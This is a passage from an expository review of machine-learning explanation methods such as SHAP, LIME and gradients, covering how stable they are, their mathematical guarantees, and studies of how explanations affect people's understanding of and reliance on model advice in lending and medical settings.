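Retraining can also change an explanation because different models can fit the same data equally well. Suppose half the applicants in a lender's data have a steady income, and the same half make regular bank deposits. One training run may produce a model that approves applicants based on income, and another may produce one that approves them based on deposits. Both models give the same result for every applicant in the data, so comparing their accuracy on such data can't show which is better.

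| | Income (independent filling) | Deposits (independent filling) | Income (conditional filling) | Deposits (conditional filling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Model that uses deposits | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With independent filling, the two explanations have nothing in common, and each is faithful to its own model. The difference matters to a new applicant who has a steady income but keeps the money at another bank, because only one of the models would approve the loan. Conditional filling gives the same explanation for both models. That suits a scientist who wants results that don't depend on which of the two models training happened to produce, but the applicant couldn't tell from it what the lender's model uses.

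Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed explanations more than redrawing the background rows did on the two small datasets, which have 392 and 988 people. On the two large ones, with about 45,000 people each, redrawing the rows changed explanations more. Dataset size may explain the difference, because a small dataset leaves more room for different models to fit it equally well, but four datasets are too few to establish this.

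If retraining causes most of the variation in a lender's explanations, extra computing time for SHAP will make the explanation of the current model more precise but will not stop the explanation from changing after the next update. An engineer who wants to know whether income matters to prediction in general should explain several equally accurate models and check whether income is important in all of them.

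### More samples, exact values and repeated reports

Sampling error is the easiest of the four causes to reduce. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. On the Diabetes data, which is small enough for all 313 training rows to serve as the background, the differences almost disappeared.

The computing time looks manageable for individual decisions. Hwang and colleagues needed 24 hours for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,600 rows would take under three minutes per person. A lender that explains only its refusals could probably wait that long, but a website that needs an answer in a fraction of a second could not.

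Some models don't require sampling feature sets. For a linear model, the coefficients and the averages are enough. Sarpong and Commey point to TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees in a reasonable time. Two lenders could still get different answers from TreeSHAP on the same model if they chose different background data or different ways of filling in absent features.

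If some variation remains, Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting the spread. They give an example from German Credit, an applicant whom the model considered a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. In one run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration. In another, they were savings, checking account and credit history. The full report on five runs looks like this:

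| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Runs in which it was in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 1 |

Hwang and colleagues call a feature part of the stable core if it ranks in the top three in at least four of the five runs. No feature did so for this applicant, although the typical German Credit applicant had a stable core of three features. The four-out-of-five rule is only an illustration, and they have not tested whether it leads to better decisions.

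Averaging the runs also improves the estimate. SHAP values are averages over background rows, so if the software evaluates every set of features, the average of five runs with 100 rows each equals the result of one run with all 500 rows. A lender can report this average as its best estimate and use the spread between runs to decide how many features it can justifiably rank. Publishing the number of runs in advance would make it harder to rerun the software until a convenient explanation appeared.

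This spread measures only the randomness between runs. Five runs with the same unsuitable background data would agree closely but still compare the prediction with the wrong baseline. Hwang and colleagues leave open how to present the variation to people without technical training. For the applicant above, a ranked list of three reasons would be misleading. It would fit the five runs much better to say that savings, checking account, credit amount and credit history had similar weight.

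## Whether explanations survive small changes in the input

Two applicants with almost the same details and the same decision would expect almost the same explanation. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Repeated runs can give different explanations for the same applicant, as the previous section showed, so a fair test of stability needs enough samples to keep that variation small.

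### The local Lipschitz ratio

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. For each input x, they search for the neighbour x′ that makes this ratio largest:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for x, and the double bars are straight-line distance. A lower ratio means a more stable explanation. The name comes from the mathematical term for a function whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Categorical features can't change by tiny amounts, so for them x′ ranges only over real cases close to x.

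They want a low ratio for two reasons. An explanation meant to hold around an input should stay roughly constant there, and if it does, people can use it in place of the complex model for nearby cases.

The ratio partly depends on what a method reports. For the linear lending model in the previous section, the gradient is the same for every applicant, so its ratio is 0. The SHAP values vary with the applicant's details, and their ratio is 0.5, the size of the largest coefficient. Both explanations are exact. Multiplying every attribution by ten would multiply the ratio by ten, so comparing methods is fair only if their attributions are on similar scales. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the ratio only for comparisons.

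They tested seven methods: LIME, SHAP, gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through a network and divides it among the inputs. The search allowed 200 evaluations of each explanation method, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because they are slow, so the true maximum may be higher than the reported one. The results depended heavily on the model:

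- On artificial data with two features, LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier. For a small neural network, they varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs.
- For random forests trained on standard tabular datasets, LIME and SHAP could give very different explanations for two almost identical cases.
- For a network that reads handwritten digits, slight random noise barely changed the predicted probability but changed the explanations considerably, and LIME's and occlusion's sometimes dramatically.

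A change to a photograph that is too small for people to see can alter the saliency map while the model's label stays the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that most explanation methods at the time were not robust, and that methods that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than gradient-based ones.

### Whether the explanation or the model is at fault

An explanation can be unstable without being wrong. Suppose a lender gets credit scores between 0 and 1 from two agencies and its model returns the higher one, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂).

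| Applicant's scores | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.51 | (1, 0) |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.51 | (0, 1) |

The two gradients are √2 apart and the two applicants are 0.01 × √2 apart, so the ratio is 100. With scores of 0.501 and 0.500 it would be 1,000, and it grows without limit as the scores get closer. Yet each gradient is correct. For the first applicant, a slightly higher first score would raise the output, while a slightly higher second score would not change it. The model's slope changes abruptly, but its output never changes faster than the scores do.

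Yeh and colleagues point out that the ratio can also be unbounded for gradients of ordinary neural networks. They prefer max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation when the input changes by at most a given distance. This measure does not divide by the change in the input, so in this example it is √2 however close together the applicants are.

SHAP is stable on the same model. With a background case of 0 for both scores, it attributes 0.26 and 0.25 to the first applicant's scores and 0.25 and 0.26 to the second's, a ratio of 1. The gradient is unstable here because it measures the effect of a tiny change, and that effect differs between the two applicants.

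SHAP becomes unstable when the model's output jumps. If a model approves everyone with an income of at least £30,000, two applicants on either side of the limit get different decisions, and their SHAP values have to differ too because they add up to the output minus the average. For any method with this property and a fixed average or baseline:

L(x) ≥ |f(x) − f(x′)| / (√d × ‖x − x′‖)

Here d is the number of features and x′ is any neighbour within distance ε. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so SHAP's ratio has no upper limit near a jump. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were interested in changes that barely affect the prediction, but their formula also includes changes that affect it more. Some of the instability they found with random forests may therefore come from the forests themselves.

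They also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, for example when an image classifier responds to background noise as well as to the object. They think an explanation for an engineer tracing a fault should probably include the noise. They think one for a scientist who wants to understand the subject the model was trained on should leave the noise out, and may even have to be more stable than the model. An applicant is closer to the engineer, since the model's erratic behaviour affects the decision.

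The largest change also doesn't show how often explanations change. In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) therefore measure both the worst case and the share of nearby images for which the explanation changes substantially while the label stays the same. They found that such images are rare, which is somewhat reassuring if changes arise by accident but less so if someone is looking for them. Models whose labels were more robust also tended to have more robust explanations.

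An explanation can also be too stable. Huang and colleagues count it as a failure when a small change to the input alters the label but leaves the explanation almost the same. No method they tested was the most robust against both this failure and the opposite one.

### Smoothing and its cost

SmoothGrad makes gradients more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the two applicants in the credit-score example get gradients of about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), and the ratio falls from 100 to about 5.6. But these averages describe a neighbourhood around each applicant, and at the first applicant's exact scores, the second score still has no effect on the output.

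The table compares forecasts for the applicant with scores of 0.51 and 0.50.

| Change | Actual change in output | Forecast from gradient | Forecast from smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score up by 0.005 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.003 |
| First score up by 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.053 |
| First score down by 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.053 |
| Second score up by 0.1 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.047 |
| Second score down by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.047 |

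The gradient is exact for the tiny change. Over the four larger changes, the smoothed gradient is never exact, but its average squared error is half the gradient's. Smoothing therefore made the explanation less faithful for the tiny change but more faithful, on average, for the larger ones.

Yeh and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. The infidelity of a smoothed explanation is at most C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) times the average infidelity of the original explanation in the neighbourhood. C₁ is small if the model's behaviour varies much less across the neighbourhood than the explanation does, and C₂ is small if the explanation's errors at different points cancel out. (The bound needs C₁ to be below 1/4. The paper gives a limit of 1/√2, which would make the denominator negative.)

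In their experiments, smoothing the gradients of a digit classifier cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The gains were smaller on photographs. On ImageNet, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94, but max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

Too much smoothing removes the information from an explanation. With noise of standard deviation 10, an applicant with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 gets the explanation (0.52, 0.48), although the second score would have to rise by more than 0.7 to affect the output. With still more noise, every applicant gets (0.5, 0.5). This constant explanation is perfectly stable but contains no information about any particular applicant. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation is the best possible one if sensitivity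 is the only measure.

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) holds that every explanation method has to balance faithfulness against robustness to suit the task. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey, says that the two conflict only sometimes, and that retraining the model to handle small changes in its input can improve both. The lender would then be explaining a different model. That is reasonable before release, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the old model has already refused.

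### What stability is evidence of

Instability can show that an explanation is wrong, but only under certain conditions. In the credit-score example, raising each applicant's first score by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.10 for one and 0.09 for the other. The gradients predict rises of 0.10 and 0, so the second prediction is badly wrong. When a model's output changes slowly with its input, the same change must have nearly the same effect on two very similar applicants, so two very different predictions can't both be right. Yeh and colleagues proved that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input, the explanation's infidelity must be large somewhere near that input.

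This argument doesn't apply if the model's output itself jumps, or if the explanation is meant only for changes smaller than the distance to the next bend. Stability also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation that is the same for every input passes every test of stability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones. Researchers can use stability to filter explanations, but they still need to test separately whether the remaining ones are faithful.

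The inputs in a stability test also have to be close together. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the similarity of SHAP values over pairs of texts with the same label, such as two positive film reviews. One review may praise the acting and the other the music, so faithful explanations should differ. Sakib and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of inconsistent reasoning, though they acknowledge that noise from SHAP also affects the score.

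### Guarantees for smooth models

Researchers have proved limits on how unstable some methods can be. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a version of LIME for features on a continuous scale. C-LIME draws variants of the input from a normal distribution centred on it and fits a linear model to the outputs, without weighting the variants or dropping any features. With enough samples, the two methods give the same attribution to feature i:

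φᵢ(x) = cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

Here a is a random variant of x, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, and cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly the feature and the output vary together. If the length of the model's gradient never exceeds G, the stability ratio of both methods is at most G/σ. A flatter model or a wider neighbourhood therefore gives a stronger guarantee of stability.

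The paper states a limit half as large, G/(2σ), because its proof drops a factor of 2. In the credit-score example, G is 1 and σ is 0.1, so the actual ratio of about 5.6 exceeds the stated limit of 5 but not the corrected limit of 10.

These limits hold for averages over unlimited samples. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues also tested finite samples on small networks, including one that predicted the bankruptcy of Polish companies from 15 features. They compared the explanation for each test case with those for ten close neighbours. The largest difference approached zero as the number of samples grew, levelling off at about 200 samples for SmoothGrad and at a higher number for C-LIME.

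For SHAP, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved a limit that allows for exceptions. Take two random cases within a distance r of each other. Suppose that, with a probability of at least 1 − α, the model's outputs for them differ by at most L times the distance between them. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − β:

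‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x − x′‖

With 16 features and L = 1, the explanations can differ by up to eight times the distance between the inputs. In the credit-score example, the limit on this ratio is about 2.8, and the actual ratio is 1. The probability β of an exception is at least α and may be larger, because SHAP also queries the model with some features set to zero. These inputs may be unlike any real case, so a model that is smooth on real data may not be smooth on them.

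Khan and colleagues trained versions of a network with no limit, a loose limit and a tight limit on how sharply the output could change with the input. Tighter limits made the explanations more stable. Measured stability always exceeded the guaranteed minimum, often by a wide margin. They also compared LIME and SHAP on four datasets from OpenXAI and found that neither was consistently more stable. LIME was more stable on all four when the model was a neural network, while SHAP was more stable on three of the four when it was a logistic regression.

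An explanation can be guaranteed to be stable without being informative. An earlier section showed that even when a model's steepness is limited, its gradient at one input may rule out nothing about its behavior on other inputs.

### When two different answers are both right

Smoothing can't always make an explanation both stable and useful, because sometimes a person has two good options in opposite directions. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) gives the example of a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background.

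Let x be the brightness of the background minus that of the person, and let the website's score be x². Suppose it accepts pictures with a score of at least 0.49, so x must be at least 0.7 or at most −0.7, and that users can change x by at most 1. The options for rejected pictures are:

| Value of x | Changes that lead to acceptance |
|---|---|
| Between −0.7 and −0.3 | Only a darker background |
| Between −0.3 and 0.3 | Either a darker or a lighter background |
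| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | Only a lighter background |

A useful attribution is negative in the first row and positive in the last. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in the middle row. At that point, a user with two ways to succeed gets no advice. The gradient, 2x, is zero at x = 0, and smoothing it changes nothing because the average is still 2x. For every user to get advice, the attribution has to jump, so two users with almost identical pictures will get opposite instructions, both correct.

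Fokkema and colleagues proved that, for any reasonable definition of what the user wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both give useful advice whenever any is available and avoid sudden jumps as the input changes. The result also covers counterfactuals. The nearest counterfactual always gives good advice if any is available, but it jumps where two are equally near. Such ties may be rare, but a jump affects everybody close to it. When Fokkema and colleagues tested methods including LIME and SHAP on two rejected pictures, every method failed to give usable advice for at least one of them.

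The conflict disappears if the accepted inputs form a region without holes or dents, as they do for a linear classifier, because there is then always a single nearest counterfactual and it changes smoothly. Otherwise, Fokkema and colleagues would put useful advice before stability. They also suggest reporting all the directions that work. Two users with nearly identical pictures and x near 0 would then both learn that either a darker or a lighter background would work.

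### Whether the prediction survives when features are added

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use "stability" to describe a model's prediction, rather than how an explanation changes with the input. They keep the features that an explanation selects as important, hide the rest, and check whether the prediction stays the same when some of the hidden features are restored. In one of their examples, a network recognises a loggerhead turtle from the parts of a photograph that LIME selects, but its prediction changes to a coral reef when three more small patches are visible.

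They define two versions:

- **Hard stability.** The selection is hard-stable with radius r if revealing any set of up to r hidden features leaves the prediction unchanged.
- **Soft stability.** The stability rate for radius r is the share of all such sets, including the empty one, that leave the prediction unchanged.

Checking every set quickly becomes impractical. The photographs in their experiments have 196 patches, of which the explanation selects 49. There are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three of the other 147. Jin and colleagues therefore try N random sets and count how often the prediction stays the same. To estimate the stability rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, they need:

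N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1, this takes 150 queries, regardless of the number of features or the model's complexity. The paper also gives a certificate for hard stability, which needs only 22 queries at the same settings. If all 22 leave the prediction unchanged, we can be 90% confident that at most 10% of the sets would change it. This is a weaker guarantee than hard stability itself, which allows no exceptions.

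The experiments used 2,000 photographs and 10,653 tweets, and treated the top 25% of features as the explanation. On the photographs, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by gradient-based methods and then random selections. On the tweets, the methods' stability rates were hard to tell apart.

An earlier method guaranteed hard stability by averaging the model's predictions over many copies of the input with features hidden at random. If each feature stays visible with probability λ, the method can guarantee a radius of at most 1/(2λ), so a radius of 2 requires hiding three quarters of the features on average, which reduces accuracy. The sampling certificate doesn't require averaging, but Jin and colleagues found that a milder form of it, with at least half the features visible, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. With averaging, the guarantee applies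 to the averaged model, which the provider would also have to use for its decisions.

A selection of features can have a high stability rate without explaining the decision. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who meet all ten of its conditions, and its model treats a hidden condition as unmet. If an explanation of an approval selects no features, the model refuses the applicant when given only that selection, and it still refuses when any one to nine of the conditions are revealed. The empty selection is therefore hard-stable with radius 9, and its stability rate for radius 10 is 1,023/1,024, even though the original decision was an approval. Both measures compare the predictions made after revealing more features with the prediction from the selected features alone, so an auditor should first check that the selected features reproduce the original decision.

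### Whether instability can be corrected

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that instability results from approximating a complex function with a simpler surrogate and is "not a correctable limitation of specific methods". Leonelli cites Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola for this claim, but they suggested ways to make explanations robust. Leonelli proposes having language models work with a Bayesian network, an explicit map of how facts and probabilities depend on one another, whose reasoning people can inspect.

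The evidence contradicts the claim as a general statement. In the credit-score example, the gradient uses no fitted surrogate and has a stability ratio of at least 100, while C-LIME, which fits a linear surrogate to the same model, has a ratio of about 5.6. A simple surrogate can be stable even when the model's output jumps. For a model that returns 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, C-LIME's attribution rises and falls smoothly around the threshold, and its ratio never exceeds 0.24/σ², or 24 when σ is 0.1.

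Some instability also comes from choices that developers can change. Khan and colleagues point out that LIME's software for tabular data can sort each feature into bins before fitting its linear model. Two applicants on either side of a bin's edge may then get completely different explanations, however smooth the lender's model is. Binning is optional, and C-LIME leaves it out.

Leonelli is right that greater stability can reduce accuracy. A wide neighbourhood makes a linear surrogate steadier but less accurate for small changes at the point itself. The conflict that Fokkema and colleagues identified does not depend on surrogates, and it can't be resolved as long as an explanation must give a single direction. Even if a website published a formula as readable as x², it would still have to choose between a darker and a lighter background for each user, or mention both.

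*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) similarly claims that methods that can only query a model will always leave a gap between the explanation and the model's actual reasoning. Stability guarantees do not refute this claim about faithfulness, because a stable explanation can still be false.

The guarantees also don't settle the matter for language models, Leonelli's main concern, because the guarantees apply to features such as income, which can change by an arbitrarily small amount. Replacing one word in a benefit claim is not a small change in this sense, and a single "not" can rightly reverse both the decision and its explanation.

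## Whether people understand explanations and decide better with them

An explanation can be faithful and stable and still be no help to the person who reads it. Researchers have tested how well explanations serve people by asking four different questions:

1. Do readers find the explanation clear?
2. Do they understand what it means?
3. Can they use it to predict the model's output on other inputs? Researchers call this simulatability.
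4. Do they make better decisions with it?

Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. In the first section, an applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean record got a SHAP value of −1/8 for each feature. A chart of these values has two equal bars and is easy to read, so the applicant may well call it clear. Understanding it requires knowing that each bar is a share of the gap between the applicant's score and the average score. Predicting the model requires working out that a steady income alone will not bring approval, which the chart does not make obvious. A loan officer who can predict the model perfectly may still not know whether a particular refusal is a mistake.

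### What different readers need

The right question to ask depends on who the reader is and what that person has to do.

| Reader | Task | A suitable test of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find faults and foresee how the model will behave on new data | Plant a fault and count how many developers find it |
| Domain expert, such as a doctor or loan officer | Decide whether to accept one output | Compare the expert's decisions with and without the explanation, separately for right and wrong outputs |
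| Auditor | Judge whether the model follows a rule across many cases | Mix models that follow the rule with models that break it, and count correct verdicts |
| Person affected by a decision | Spot a wrong fact, contest the decision or change the outcome | Ask what would have changed the decision, and run the answer through the model |

For developers, simulatability is close to the goal itself. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practice, describes interpretability as a match between the user's mental model of a system and its actual behaviour, and cites evidence that a better match helps people debug.

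Domain experts need to know when to disagree with the model. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten UK radiologists judged how far lung cancers had spread, with advice from a simulated AI system. They rated three kinds of explanation as useful for confirming or challenging the advice, and said they would be more willing to adopt a system that provided such explanations. Willingness to adopt a system reflects trust, but a hospital also needs to know whether its radiologists would make fewer mistakes.

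### Everyday explanation and the cost of brevity

People rarely explain things to each other with a complete list of causes. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how they do it, and drew out several findings for people who build explanation software:

- Explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than some other event that they expected.
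- Explanations are selective. People pick one or two causes out of many, and their choice is biased.
- Explanations are social. What a person says depends on what they think the listener already believes.

Miller adds that statistical generalisations alone do not satisfy people. "Applicants like you often default" leaves the listener asking why they do.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) argues that contrast matters because people tend to ask contrastive questions when something has surprised them, and because contrastive answers take less effort to give and to follow. *Explainable AI* (2017) makes a related point, taken from the philosopher Peter Lipton, that answering such a question requires understanding only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of either.

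Explanations that select only a few features leave out information that a longer attribution would show. Suppose a lender's model adds up points for ten features and approves anyone with at least 600. The average applicant scores 620, and one applicant scores 570. Because the model is a sum, each SHAP value is the number of points the applicant gains or loses on that feature compared with the average.

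| Feature | Attribution in points |
|---|---|
| Debts | −24 |
| Savings | +22 |
| Income | −20 |
| Payment history | +16 |
| Recent loan applications | −14 |
| Time at current address | −13 |
| Time in current job | −10 |
| Card balance | −9 |
| Age of oldest account | +8 |
| Number of accounts | −6 |
| **Total** | **−50** |

A lender writing for a lay reader might shorten this to "debts, income and recent loan applications". All three did lower the score, but the applicant can no longer see that the score is 30 points short. Bringing debts alone to the average would add only 24 points, while bringing both debts and income to the average would add enough. The short version also leaves out time at the current address, which counted almost as much as recent loan applications.

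Leaving out the savings may do the most harm. An applicant who reads the short list might sensibly use their savings to pay off the debts. If that brought both features to the average, the score would gain 24 points from the lower debts but lose 22 from the lower savings.

The lender could correct the total by adding a line for "all other features: +8". But that line would hide the fact that four of the seven remaining features took away a total of 38 points, while the other three added 46.

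A short answer can be complete if the question is narrower. Suppose the lender approved the same applicant a year ago with 604 points. Since then the applicant has applied for several other loans, which lowered the score by 20 points, and changed jobs, which lowered it by 14. These two changes fully explain why the applicant was refused this year but not last year. Debts have the largest attribution in the table, but they do not belong in this answer because they have not changed.

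To give this answer, the lender has to know what the applicant is comparing the refusal with, which may not be the average that SHAP usually uses as its baseline. Miller's findings also describe which explanations people give and accept, so they mainly show what makes an explanation plausible. A short causal explanation that addresses what the listener wants to know can be persuasive even if it is not true of the model.

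### Whether readers understand what they see

Even data scientists often misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. All of them had a printed tutorial. Some used SHAP, and the others used a generalized additive model, an interpretable model that adds up one curve for each feature.

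The researchers had planted problems for the participants to find. For 10% of the high earners, they had replaced the person's age with 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants showed any suspicion when asked about age and income. One of the others said that age 38 seemed to have the most positive influence: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one person noticed that three job categories were the same employer under different names. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

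Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools, and asked them to describe what the score axis of each chart represented.

| Description of the score axis | Explanation of one prediction | Explanation of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis label | 23.4% | 48.2% |
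| Wrong or missing | 54.6% | 48.0% |

Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels in the data. These percentages cover users of both tools, so people may still misread a model that they can read directly. Users of the additive model did, however, answer more factual questions about the charts correctly and find the work less demanding than SHAP users did.

The researchers showed about half the participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This lowered people's confidence in the model, but not their ratings of how ready it was for use. About two thirds of all participants gave a favourable rating. Those who read the charts more accurately tended to give lower ratings.

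The survey may understate what people can do, because describing an axis in words is harder than seeing which bar is longest. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they had difficulty separating general understanding of the charts from deeper understanding of the scores. But a developer who thinks a SHAP value is a prediction will make mistakes even if they read the order of the bars correctly.

Recent research on lay readers mostly measures what they think of an explanation. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to measure how well end users understand explanations. It describes earlier work in which people rated how understandable several displays seemed, and strongly preferred a LIME or SHAP chart with a ChatGPT summary to the chart alone. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), people rated pairs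 of short texts based on SHAP values. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), ten novices and ten experts generated and interpreted explanations in a study meant to measure usability and satisfaction.

Ratings like these can't show whether a reader knows what a number refers to. In the ten-feature example, a better test would be to ask the applicant, after they read the short list of reasons, whether paying off the debts from savings would lead to approval. Researchers can check the answer by running the changed application through the model, so they don't have to rely on the applicant's opinion of the explanation.

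People can also prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their performance. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) proposes a new way to explain image classifiers and reports a test in which 43 people saw only the parts of a photograph that an explanation kept, then guessed what the photograph showed. They were right 89.7% of the time with the new method and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, an older kind of heat map. Yet they chose the new method as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. The paper calls the guessing task "forward simulation", but participants had to identify the object, not predict the model's output. Someone could therefore recognise a husky without learning anything about a model's mistake in classifying it as a wolf.

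An experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, published in 2021, measured simulatability more directly. As Kaur and colleagues describe it, the experiment varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its workings. People found models with few features easier to simulate. Neither factor affected how willing they were to follow the model's predictions, and showing people too much of the model could overload them with information and lead them to follow it when it was wrong. People who can predict a model may therefore still miss its errors.

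### Following advice when it is right and when it is wrong

An expert who takes advice from a model can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that makes advice more persuasive will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance at the same time. Suppose the model is right in a share a of cases. If adding an explanation raises people's accuracy by g when the model is right and lowers it by l when the model is wrong, the overall effect is:

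change in accuracy = a × g − (1 − a) × l

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Each person judged every photograph with and without help from a model that classified ten of the 12 correctly. The table shows how the help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

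| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the model's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation gave the largest gain and the largest loss. Compared with the bare prediction, the gain g was 4.8 points and the loss l was 6.5, so by the formula, average accuracy is higher with the written explanation whenever the model is right more than about 58% of the time. The overall differences between the four groups were not statistically significant, but the extra loss from written explanations of wrong predictions was significant. Average accuracy counts every error equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor.

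These written explanations were also designed to be plausible. One model made the diagnosis, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote a justification for it. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about this kind of arrangement. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V tended to present a mole's ordinary irregularities as textbook signs of melanoma. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

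Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease in photographs of skin conditions. The doctors' first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the model's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions hardly affected them. The researchers attribute this to expertise, but the doctors also had very few correct answers that a wrong prediction could change. Better evidence for the researchers' view is that 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the model more.

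According to MIT IMES, the doctors did best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy was 8.1 points higher than with the written explanation, but if there were really no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 27% of the time (p = 0.268). Researchers usually require that probability to be below 5%.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 participants. Misleading explanations made medical students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

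In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. They gave 27 students visual puzzles with one panel of a pattern missing. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each step.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
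|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate but not more confident, and the explanation made them more confident but not more accurate.

In a second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 solved ten puzzles each. One group worked alone, and the other four had an AI that was right about six puzzles and wrong about four. Students who saw a fluent written explanation corrected 13 of 80 AI errors (16.2%), while those who saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%).

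Although the difference looks large, it is only tentative evidence that explanations hide errors. A test of whether the four AI-assisted groups differed in this respect gave p = 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The explanations also came from a different model than the probabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, wrote the explanations, while the probabilities came from a network trained on this kind of puzzle, whose errors may have been easier to spot.

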